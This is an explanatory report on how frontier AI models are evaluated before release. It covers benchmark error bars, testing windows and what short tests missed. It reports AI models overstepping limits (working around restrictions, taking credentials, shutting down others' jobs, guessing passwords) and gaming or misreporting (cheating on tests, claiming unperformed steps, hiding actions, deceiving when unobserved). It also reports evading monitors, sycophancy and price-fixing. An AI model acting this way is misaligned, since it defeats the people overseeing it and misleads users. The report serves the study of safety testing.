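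Reporting the highest score can also be the cautious choice. In a test of dangerous abilities, it is safer to assume that the model can do whatever its best run showed. For many of its tests of this kind, Anthropic used whichever snapshot of Opus 4.6 scored highest. A company may report its best result either to promote a model or to avoid understating its dangers, so readers need to know the purpose of each score.

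### What too few tasks conceal

According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, a difference of half a task out of 500.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample of all the similar tasks someone could have written. Another sample would give a slightly different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a single run, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of tasks. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

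Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, because both tend to score low on the same tasks and some of the variation cancels out. But even if the two Claude models' scores had a correlation of 0.9 across tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points, eight times the gap between their scores, so the benchmark cannot be used to tell which model is better at this kind of work.

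Anthropic averaged its Opus 4.6 result over 25 runs, which reduces the uncertainty from tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. If a model always solves the same 400 tasks and always fails the other 100, every run will give 80%, but the standard error will still be 1.8 points because a different 500 tasks might have been easier or harder.

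Most models fall between these extremes. Miller gives an example in which the chance of solving a task is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, his formula gives these standard errors:

| Runs of each task | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 1.3 |
| unlimited | 1.3 |

The first few repetitions of each task help most, and after that only adding tasks can make the score much more precise. With more computers, a team can rerun existing tasks overnight, but people usually need much longer to write and check new ones.

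### What a single run conceals

Many developers and researchers still publish a score from a single run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on SWE-bench Verified with two harnesses, testing 12 configurations ten times each for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with nothing changed between runs, so a team that ran it once could have published either number.

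Differences also persisted at a setting that should, in theory, make a model give the same answer every time. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of the text and then followed different strategies.

A single run can also understate what a model can do in several attempts. One model solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% figure may matter most to a safety tester, because someone misusing a model can try again.

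### Differences between computers

Repeating a benchmark cannot correct an error that affects every run in the same way. Anthropic staff noticed that their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of computer errors. Their system stopped any task that exceeded its recommended memory even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system enforced the limit less strictly.

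Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test of one model at six levels of computing resources, with the same harness and tasks. The score was 6 points higher with unlimited resources than with the strictest limits. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra room mainly prevented crashes and did not significantly change the score. Beyond that, the model could use methods that needed a lot of memory, which made the test easier. On SWE-bench, five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

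A team could run Terminal-Bench a hundred times under the strictest limits and get a very precise score, but it would still be several points lower than the same model would get on a larger machine. Anthropic found the problem because someone compared the results with an outside source and investigated the difference, which a team hours from a launch might not do. The company now advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test conditions are documented and matched. By that standard, GPT-5's 0.4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.1 meant very little, even ignoring the missing tasks.

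Anthropic staff also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, though they did not measure this formally. They recommend running tests at several times and on several days. For Opus 4.6, the company split its 15 runs of Terminal-Bench into three batches at different times. A team with one night left can finish all 15 runs by renting more computers, but it cannot spread them over several days.

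## How long do safety testers get before a model is released?

In cases since late 2024 where someone published the figure, external testers had between three working days and about five weeks to test a new model before its release. Testers of some earlier models had months. The figures vary too much between developers and testers to show a steady decline, although some testers say they now get days instead of weeks. The number of days is only a rough guide to how much testing was possible, because testers may have to share access to the model, work on an early checkpoint or do without important information.

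### Published testing windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a post by the blogger miclchen, collects testing times from METR's reports and developers' system cards. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research. Miclchen made spot checks and corrections, but advised anyone who needs verified figures to consult the original documents. Many models are missing because nobody disclosed how long their testers had.

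Most of the table below comes from that list. The last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and GPT-5.5's release date comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). A dash marks a detail missing from the list.

| Model and release date | Tester | First access or start of testing | Days until release | Time spent testing | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | red-teamers | early March | about 70 | continued after release | snapshots from several stages |
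| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 September | 9 | 6 days | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | – | mostly one week | – |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | – | – | 7 days | earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | – | 15 days or three weeks | – |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 10 July | 28 | three weeks | pre-release checkpoint |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 22 September | 7 | less than a week | early snapshot |
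| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 November | – | two weeks | pre-release checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 13 November | 11 | 8 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | – | – | 3 working days | – |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio (a biosecurity group) | 2 April | 21 | 8 days | two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6, 9 July 2026 | four private red-teaming firms | 3 June | 36 | over a month | safeguards changed during testing |

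Testers usually stop work before the release. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before release, and METR had preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's system card and METR's report give different figures for how long the same work took. Both may be right, because one may include preparation or writing.

The table omits two older models because their testing times are too poorly documented. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release, but that date does not show when each expert first used the model. Google said external groups had tested Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks".

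### A steady decline or wide variation?

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had six months to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-4 but only days to evaluate o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved in the testing said it had become less thorough and lacked resources. Sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

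The published figures support only part of this account. GPT-4's testing seems to have lasted months. But METR had at least 15 days to test o3, more than twice as long as it had spent on o1-preview seven months earlier. Other testers of o3 may have had much less time.

METR's testing time with OpenAI's models rose for about a year, then fell. METR spent 6 days on o1-preview, 7 days on GPT-4.5, at least 15 days on o3 and o4-mini, three weeks on GPT-5, and two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These are the most comparable figures available because the tester and developer are the same in each case.

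UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell, though less than it first appears, because the figures mix calendar days with working days. It had five working days (seven calendar days) before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about six (eight calendar days) for Opus 4.5, and three for Opus 4.6. Its time roughly halved between the two Opus releases, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that also tests models, had a one-week window for both.

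The longest early test periods also involved a different kind of work. GPT-4o's red-teamers tested versions from several stages of training over months, whereas METR's figures each cover a single block of work. The closest recent equivalent to GPT-4o's testing is the red-teaming of GPT-5.6, which began about five weeks before general release rather than about ten. That is a large drop, but it is based on only two models. The firms testing GPT-5.6 also had a narrower job, looking mainly for universal jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards that work for many harmful requests).

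In July 2026, some testers again reported getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after more than a month of external red-teaming. Both can be true because developers decide which testers get access and when. Developers may also be less willing to publish very short testing periods, in which case the table makes testing look less rushed than it is.

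### What a day of testing is worth

Two testers with a week each may be able to do very different amounts of work, partly because developers limit how fast testers can use a model. Axios reports that researchers often get a single connection with a usage cap, share it with other testers and quickly reach the cap. Suppose a tester wants to run 200 tasks five times each, and every attempt uses two million tokens. The whole test needs two billion tokens, which takes about 7 days of continuous running at a cap of 200,000 tokens a minute. If three testers share the cap equally, it takes about 21 days, so a tester with a one-week window could finish only a third of it. Longer tasks also use more computing power, so the same cap allows less testing.

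The number of testers matters too. More than 70 experts from Microsoft's AI Red Team took part in testing GPT-5, according to the system card that miclchen quotes. If all of them had worked full time for one week, a team of five would have needed 14 weeks to put in the same hours. However, Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so its team was not independent. Adding testers also doesn't shorten every task, because someone has to build and debug a new test before others can run it.

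Frequent releases leave small testing teams less time for each model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with gaps of about nine and ten weeks. A group that spent five weeks on each model would spend more than half its time on OpenAI alone. Longer testing windows would therefore help less if testers lacked the staff to use them.

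Testers may also test a different version from the one the public gets. A former OpenAI technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that were still changing, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models, according to The Decoder. A late checkpoint might behave almost exactly like the final model, but further safety training could change how often a model refuses harmful requests.

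In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) support giving testers more time but acknowledge that a model may change considerably over a month of testing. Testers who start early may therefore evaluate a version that differs from the one released. They could avoid this by designing their tests on an early checkpoint and repeating the most important ones on the final model, but only if they get the final model before release.

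Safeguards can change late as well. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not verify that the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 worked. OpenAI said its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for cyberattacks. In a case like this, the useful testing time runs from the last important change to the release, and it may be much shorter than the time since testers first got access.

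### Access and information

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers can only send the model requests and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. With grey-box access, they can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, they can examine all of its internal calculations and retrain it as they choose. Deeper access increases the risk that a tester leaks secrets or misuses the model, which is one reason developers restrict access.

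Deeper access can make some tests much faster. Suppose a model would choose the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. If a tester asks the question 20 times and counts the correct answers, the estimate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. If the tester can see the probability the model assigns to each answer, a single attempt may be enough to read off the 30%. This works best for short answers and would not help much with tasks where a model spends hours writing and running code.

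Information about how the developer built and tested the model can also save testers time. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, it may lack the knowledge or it may be refusing. Reading the model's written reasoning or testing a version trained without refusals can help testers tell which. If they can do neither, they may spend much of the testing period trying to find out.

But Charnock and colleagues point out that detailed documents are less useful when the testing period is short, because nobody will have time to read and act on them. They also argue that one kind of access cannot fully replace another. For example, a month of asking the model questions may not reveal a hidden behaviour that testers would find more easily by examining its internal workings.

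They judge that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because testers then have to rely on existing tests and usually lack time to build new ones or rerun those that failed. They based this on published evaluations, earlier research and discussions with experts, not an experiment. They also note that longer windows take up the developer's staff and may delay a release. Most of the windows in the table are shorter than the 20 business days that is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice.

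When UK AISI tested GPT-5.6, OpenAI let it see things that real attackers could not: the exact wording of OpenAI's safety policies, the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations, and that system's verdicts in real time. OpenAI says that UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing so far, often within hours. The extra information probably helped, but nobody repeated the tests without it, so it is unclear how much.

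METR also had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the model's unedited reasoning, and answered questions about the company's own findings. METR still could not measure Sol's abilities reliably, because the model cheated so often on the tests. METR tried to estimate the length of task, in human working time, at which Sol would fail half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. More time might have let METR build tests that were harder to cheat on, but more runs of the same tests would not have made the estimate reliable.

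Access can come with conditions on what testers may publish. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says it did not change any conclusions because of this review, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. Such reviews also take time, so testers who want to publish before a release may have to finish testing sooner.

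Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, believes that many of these problems, including short windows and limited access, arise because developers give access voluntarily. Testers therefore "have to stay on their good side", he told Axios. A tester who complains publicly about having three days may fear getting none next time, so public complaints may understate how unhappy testers are.

A long window before public release can also start too late. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should happen during training, because a capable model with harmful aims could do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. OpenAI has accepted part of this argument for its own checks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company required alignment tests before it used Astra internally and restricted its use at first. Some of the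 windows in the table might disappear if they were measured back from internal deployment instead of public release.

### How the US government changed the schedule

In 2026, the US government began to influence how long testers had and who could test first. In May, it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, an executive order told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Another law firm, Pillsbury, notes that this period comes before a model's release to other trusted partners, which may come before general release.

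Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate for such a powerful model. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June, after the government had been previewing it for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

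CAISI then carried out more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a source described this as a green light from the government, but that a White House official replied that companies need no permission and that testing is voluntary.

The preview probably gave the four private red-teaming firms more time. They had 23 days of access to GPT-5.6 before the preview began and 36 days before the general release. If OpenAI would otherwise have released the model to everyone on 26 June, the government's request gave the firms 13 more days, an increase of more than half. OpenAI says it addressed everything these firms found before the launch. But about 20 companies were already using the model during those 13 days, so some outside use began before the extra testing was finished.

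OpenAI objected to making such previews routine, arguing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that they keep the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems against attack. Longer windows do have this drawback, although OpenAI also loses sales when it delays a release. By August, the government was planning to review only closed models, whose developers keep control of them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Models with published weights would be exempt, even though developers can't withdraw them after release.

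In September, by contrast, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI. The request also affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

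UK AISI still had access to some new models. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that the institute had recently tested GPT-6 Astra and that Anthropic had given it Mythos Preview in April. The US government reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted 17 days.

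When testers work one after another, even a short interruption leaves less time for those later in line. Suppose a developer has a model ready 30 days before its planned release. If the American and British institutes test it at the same time, each has 30 days. If the Americans go first and take 20, the British have 10. If the Americans take all 30, the British have none unless the developer delays the release, even if nobody meant to cut their time.

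Losing a second tester can also mean losing findings, since two institutes may notice different problems, as the students testing the text editor did. No one has measured how much the institutes' findings overlap.

UK AISI cannot by itself prevent this from happening again. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), it has no legal power to make companies share their models, and Britain would have to pass legislation to give it that power. Until then, the length of its testing windows depends on the goodwill of American companies and, as events in September showed, on what the US government asks of them.

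## What was missed or left undone in short testing windows?

In the best-documented case, a 24-hour test missed a new model's most worrying behaviour, which staff discovered only after they had started using the model for their own work. In other cases, testers ran out of time to explain a result, declined to draw a conclusion, or relied on a model to repair the tests it was taking. Nearly all of this evidence consists of admissions by developers and evaluators, which show that the work was incomplete but rarely whether a longer window would have changed the outcome.

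Most of the admissions come from Anthropic, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic rushes more than its rivals. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of one of its system cards, calls the company more transparent than any other leading developer and says this openness made the critique possible. Like the corrections to system cards, these admissions cover only what a developer noticed and chose to publish, so a company that doesn't monitor how its staff use a new model may report no problems only because it didn't look for them.

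### The 24-hour test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let its staff work with a new model as soon as tests during training suggested a version was ready. Early results for Claude Mythos Preview pointed to a much larger jump in ability than usual, and the company worried the model might damage its internal systems. So, for the first time, it kept a model out of internal tools where models act on their own, such as Claude Code, until the model had passed a 24-hour alignment test.

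Only a small group could use the model during those 24 hours. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen lightweight checks in parallel. The checks that Anthropic lists include these:

| Check | What it examined |
|---|---|
| Automated behavioural audit | how the model behaves in many simulated situations created by another AI model |
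| The same audit with the model's internal sense of being tested suppressed | whether it behaves worse when it is less aware of the test |
| Tests of evading safeguards | whether it could get around monitoring if it tried |
| Sandbagging checks | whether it deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities |
| Reasoning in a single step | how much it can work out without writing anything down |
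| Replay of a week of real coding requests | what it does with the work that staff actually give it |
| Review of training records | how it had recently behaved during training |
| Red-teaming by security specialists | whether it would steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys |

The team found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing harmful aims. It refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure, and once told a user about malicious instructions it had received instead of following them. The team also found some warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor, and it could do more reasoning without writing it down. It sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it hadn't, or submitted mathematical proofs that it knew were wrong. One day of testing was enough to find several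 problems that came up again in the full assessment.

The team combined its findings into a single recommendation to proceed. Research leaders reviewed it and lifted the block, and staff began using the model on 24 February 2026.

### What the test missed

Anthropic published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April. By then the company had seen a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. The model had worked around technical restrictions, obtained credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give it, published internal material against a user's wishes, and shut down other people's evaluation jobs. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, it seemed to recognise that an action was forbidden and then tried to hide what it had done.

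Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. The 24-hour test had caught none of the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only during later, monitored use.

The test's main conclusion still held up. After a long investigation, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been taking reckless shortcuts to finish users' tasks and had no hidden aim. Much of the 24-hour test looked for signs that the model was plotting against the company, but the actual problems arose because it was very capable and sometimes careless. In tests that isolated the model's inclinations, every version looked safer than Opus 4.6. The added risk came from its greater abilities and the new kinds of work that staff could give it. Even a longer test would therefore have been reassuring if it only compared how willing the two models were to misbehave.

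In a later retrospective, Anthropic concluded that the test had not put the model under enough pressure in long working sessions, and gave three reasons:

- The AI model that runs the automated audit finds it hard to fake a very long session convincingly. The worst behaviours are also rare, so testers need a large number of sessions to see them.
- Anthropic limited access to a small group as a precaution, but a small group cannot give a model the variety of work that it meets in everyday use.
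- The 24-hour limit encouraged testers to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

The test's one-day length does not fully explain why it failed, because only the last reason is purely about time. A longer test would have produced more sessions, but not more realistic ones, and the same small group would still have given the model a narrow range of work. Anthropic had also run its automated audit regularly during training, and those earlier runs had not shown how serious the problem was either. The training records contained milder examples of similar cheating, but nobody could tell how the model would behave in real use.

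The time limit probably made the other weaknesses worse, though this is an inference. If a working session takes ten hours, testers with one day can run many copies in parallel but have little time to read the results and none to design a better session in response. Technical faults also take up more of a short test, since three hours of repairs to the evaluation harness would use an eighth of a 24-hour window but less than 1% of a two-week one. In its retrospective, Anthropic recommended rehearsing the tests on an earlier version of the model so that staff could fix such problems in advance.

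Anthropic still judged the test worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models. This seems reasonable, because the alternative had been no such test, and a one-day delay is worth accepting for a chance to catch a model that would steal its own weights. But a coarse test can do harm if people treat a pass as proof of safety. The company relied on everyday use to reveal what the test had missed, so some of the incidents affected real systems and colleagues.

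A companion report, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), acknowledges errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during the model's development. For example, staff screened training tasks for loopholes that might reward cheating, but did not find all the faulty tasks before training on them. A problem missed at this stage is harder to correct than a gap in a report, because it can shape the model's behaviour. Anthropic did not believe the errors created significant risks with this model, but said the same level of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

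### A model that helped repair its own tests

Two months earlier, according to Anthropic, its staff had used Claude Opus 4.6 to fix the code for its own evaluations under time pressure, and also to analyse the results. A model with harmful aims could use such work to hide them. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because its usual training methods were unlikely to produce a model with such aims and it had found no evidence of any. But it warned that teams on compressed schedules might accept code changes they didn't fully understand.

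The critique quoted earlier objects that Anthropic acknowledges this circularity without resolving it. The objection has some merit, since some of the evidence that Opus 4.6 had no harmful aims came from tests the model may have helped repair. But Anthropic also had other evidence, including its experience with earlier models and reports from staff who used Opus 4.6.

Honest mistakes are a more likely danger than sabotage. A model told to get a crashing test to run might remove the check that caused the crash, and a hurried engineer might accept the fix without asking why it works. If a model proposed 60 fixes in a day and each took 20 minutes to review properly, one engineer working eight hours could review only 24. Anthropic's statement describes a risk the company knowingly took, not a fault it later found, so readers can't tell from it whether any results were wrong.

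Outside testers who write their own code can check a model without relying on its repairs. But this check was limited for Opus 4.6 because one evaluator declined to give an assessment and another tested only a narrow set of behaviours.

### Evaluators who would not draw a conclusion

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second one two days later, less than two weeks before the model's release. Apollo found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual, so Apollo believed it could learn little without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and said its work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

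This is one of the clearest examples of a short window leaving work undone, because Apollo knew what kind of work was missing and why it could not do it. It needed time to invent better tests rather than to run existing ones, and inventing them may take much longer than the few extra days a developer might offer.

UK AISI tested whether an early version of the same model, Opus 4.6, would sabotage AI safety research. It did publish its findings, and reported no instances of sabotage in its set of tasks. But it cautioned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, wait until it was confident of not being caught, or behave differently because it recognised the test. UK AISI had also tried only a limited number of scenarios and had not tested for other forms of sabotage. It later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to apply to the final model, which addresses a common weakness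 of testing early versions.

Apollo often saw the model mention being tested, whereas UK AISI saw this in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The two evaluators used different scenarios, which may explain the gap. The low figure was not necessarily reassuring, because the model was also better at recognising tests. When UK AISI showed it a test conversation and a real one, it correctly identified the test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Someone who read only one of these reports could easily have misjudged the problem.

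Andon Labs, an outside company that tests AI agents, had Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending machine business for a simulated year, mainly to measure how much money it could make. During the test, the model lied to customers and suppliers and tried to fix prices with competitors. Its instructions were unusually direct about maximising profit, so it might behave better in ordinary use. Still, the result suggests that long tasks with competing pressures can reveal behaviour that narrower tests miss.

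METR has usually attached warnings to its conclusions. In its April 2025 report on o3 and o4-mini, it noted that it had tested the models for a relatively short time with simple harnesses, and that more elicitation would probably have produced higher scores. It found that o3 tried to cheat in 1% to 2% of attempts, and warned that its tests would not catch some other kinds of harmful behaviour. METR also called its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet preliminary. It found no significant evidence of dangerous abilities, but the model did impressively well on some AI research tasks where it could see its score as it worked.

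Both evaluations may have underestimated the models' abilities because there was so little time for elicitation. Failing to find dangerous abilities in a week is therefore weaker evidence than finding them. Before release, METR did not repeat either evaluation on the same model with a longer window, so the size of any underestimate is unknown.

### The rushed assessment of Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, nine days after it published the Mythos Preview system card. It gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section of the Opus 4.7 system card, with access to relevant staff messages, and asked whether the draft fairly reflected internal discussions. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a commentary on that system card, reproduces much of the reply. Mythos Preview wrote that the section was a fair summary, but that staff had assembled it under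 "real time pressure", would have liked more time to resolve some open questions, and had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases.

Anthropic replied that it broadly agreed with these limitations, according to *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* (2026). Anthropic's agreement matters more than the AI reviewer's opinion, because the reviewer knew about the time pressure only from what staff had written and was relaying their testimony.

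The main open question was how honest the model was when it didn't think it was being tested. When researchers altered its internal activity to weaken its sense of being tested, deception increased slightly more than it had in earlier models. In some of these tests, the model invented data, claimed to be human, or planted a fake security flaw in a program after failing to find a real one. Anthropic called the overall effect modest but the results moderately concerning, because they suggested that some of the model's honesty might depend on believing it was in a test. If so, other tests would overstate its honesty. Anthropic released the model before its researchers could fully explain the result.

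The shortage of evidence from internal use may be just as important. Internal use had revealed Mythos Preview's most serious problems, and Anthropic had less of this evidence for Opus 4.7. The alignment assessment still concluded that the model was "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior", according to Anthropic's launch announcement. That conclusion may well be right, especially since Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, but staff would have liked more evidence for it.

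The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Anthropic had asked the reviewer only whether the draft matched its internal discussions, not whether those discussions had reached the right answer. If staff had overlooked a problem because they were in a hurry, the reviewer would have found no messages about it.

Within those limits, such a review could still be useful. Drake Thomas of Anthropic argued that outsiders can more easily trust a company to report a model's answer honestly than to judge fairly a messy question in which it has a stake. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wanted to know what would happen if Anthropic gave the reviewer deliberately unreasonable summaries. If the reviewer approved those too, its approval of the real one would mean little. This experiment would be fairly easy to run, and without it nobody can tell how much the review adds.

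### Have later assessments improved?

Later system cards show some improvement, but not a clear move towards longer testing. Anthropic asked another model, Mythos 5, to review its assessment of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and the published review does not mention time pressure. Anthropic had told Mythos 5 to avoid reading earlier reviews, so it was not repeating or avoiding the complaint about Opus 4.7. But a review can leave out time pressure for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence that staff had enough time.

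The reviewer found two gaps in the draft. It did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, although staff had reported that it could pass on those agents' claims without checking them. It also understated how often the model made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft and promised to analyse work with multiple agents in future. Correcting the text was quick, but new tests would take longer, so that analysis had to wait for a later model.

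Anthropic was also still setting up one of its usual security tests when it released Opus 5. The test is a bug bounty, in which people earn rewards for attacking the latest model with prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads. Anthropic did run automated attacks, and in coding tasks without extra safeguards 0.56% of them succeeded, compared with 7.03% for Opus 4.8. But it had developed the coding attacks against earlier models, so human attackers working directly on Opus 5 might find weaknesses that these attacks missed.

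Some tests are left out for reasons other than haste. Anthropic sometimes skips expensive ones, such as uplift trials, when a model is no more capable than earlier ones, because the results are unlikely to change its view of the risk. This can be a sensible way to save time for models that need more scrutiny. However, Mythos Preview showed that a model with a record of good behaviour can still behave unexpectedly when people start to use it in new ways.

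Monitoring of internal use has become a regular source of evidence. For Opus 5, attempts to get around network restrictions and security filters appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked. In one case, an early version guessed passwords after losing access to a service. Anthropic had this evidence when it wrote the system card, so it could describe the behaviour to customers at launch.

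When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it had less evidence for two of its claims about alignment because staff had had less time to use the model internally. Its automated audit still did not cover very long sessions or work with multiple agents, gaps that had also been found with Mythos Preview and Opus 5. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

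External testing of Mythos 5.1 was more productive. An outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and published it in the system card. OpenAI also required alignment testing before internal use of GPT-6 Astra, so Anthropic is no longer the only company to do this.

### Doubts that did not stop a launch

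OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that a problem can reach the public even when testers have noticed it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, sometimes reinforcing their anger or encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

In an account published the following month, OpenAI said some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

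A longer trial of the same kind might not have helped, because people often like flattery and more data on what users preferred could have strengthened the case for releasing the update. Extra time would have been more useful if testers had used it to measure what made them uneasy, for example by asking the model hundreds of questions in which the user was plainly wrong and counting how often it agreed. OpenAI explained its decision by how it had weighed the evidence, not by a lack of time. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over similar concerns, even when other results looked good.

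## How does what testers find depend on how long they look?

Testers find common problems quickly and rare ones slowly, so each extra day of the same kind of testing usually turns up less than the day before. If testers know how often a behaviour appears, they can easily calculate how many trials they need to find it. Anthropic published some rates for Mythos Preview, and the rarest behaviours would probably not appear even once in thousands of ordinary sessions. Fewer trials fit into a testing window when each one takes longer, and tests have to get longer as models take on work that would occupy a person for days.

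### The chance of seeing a rare behaviour

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. It behaves well in all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so testers see the misbehaviour at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, 100 trials give testers a 63% chance of seeing it.

For a 95% chance, (1 − *p*)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is very close to e^(−*pn*), so *pn* has to reach about 3. Testers therefore need about 3/*p* trials, which is 300 for a rate of 1% and 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. Conversely, testers who see no misbehavior in *n* trials can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*, so 300 clean trials cannot rule out that the model misbehaves once in every 150 trials.

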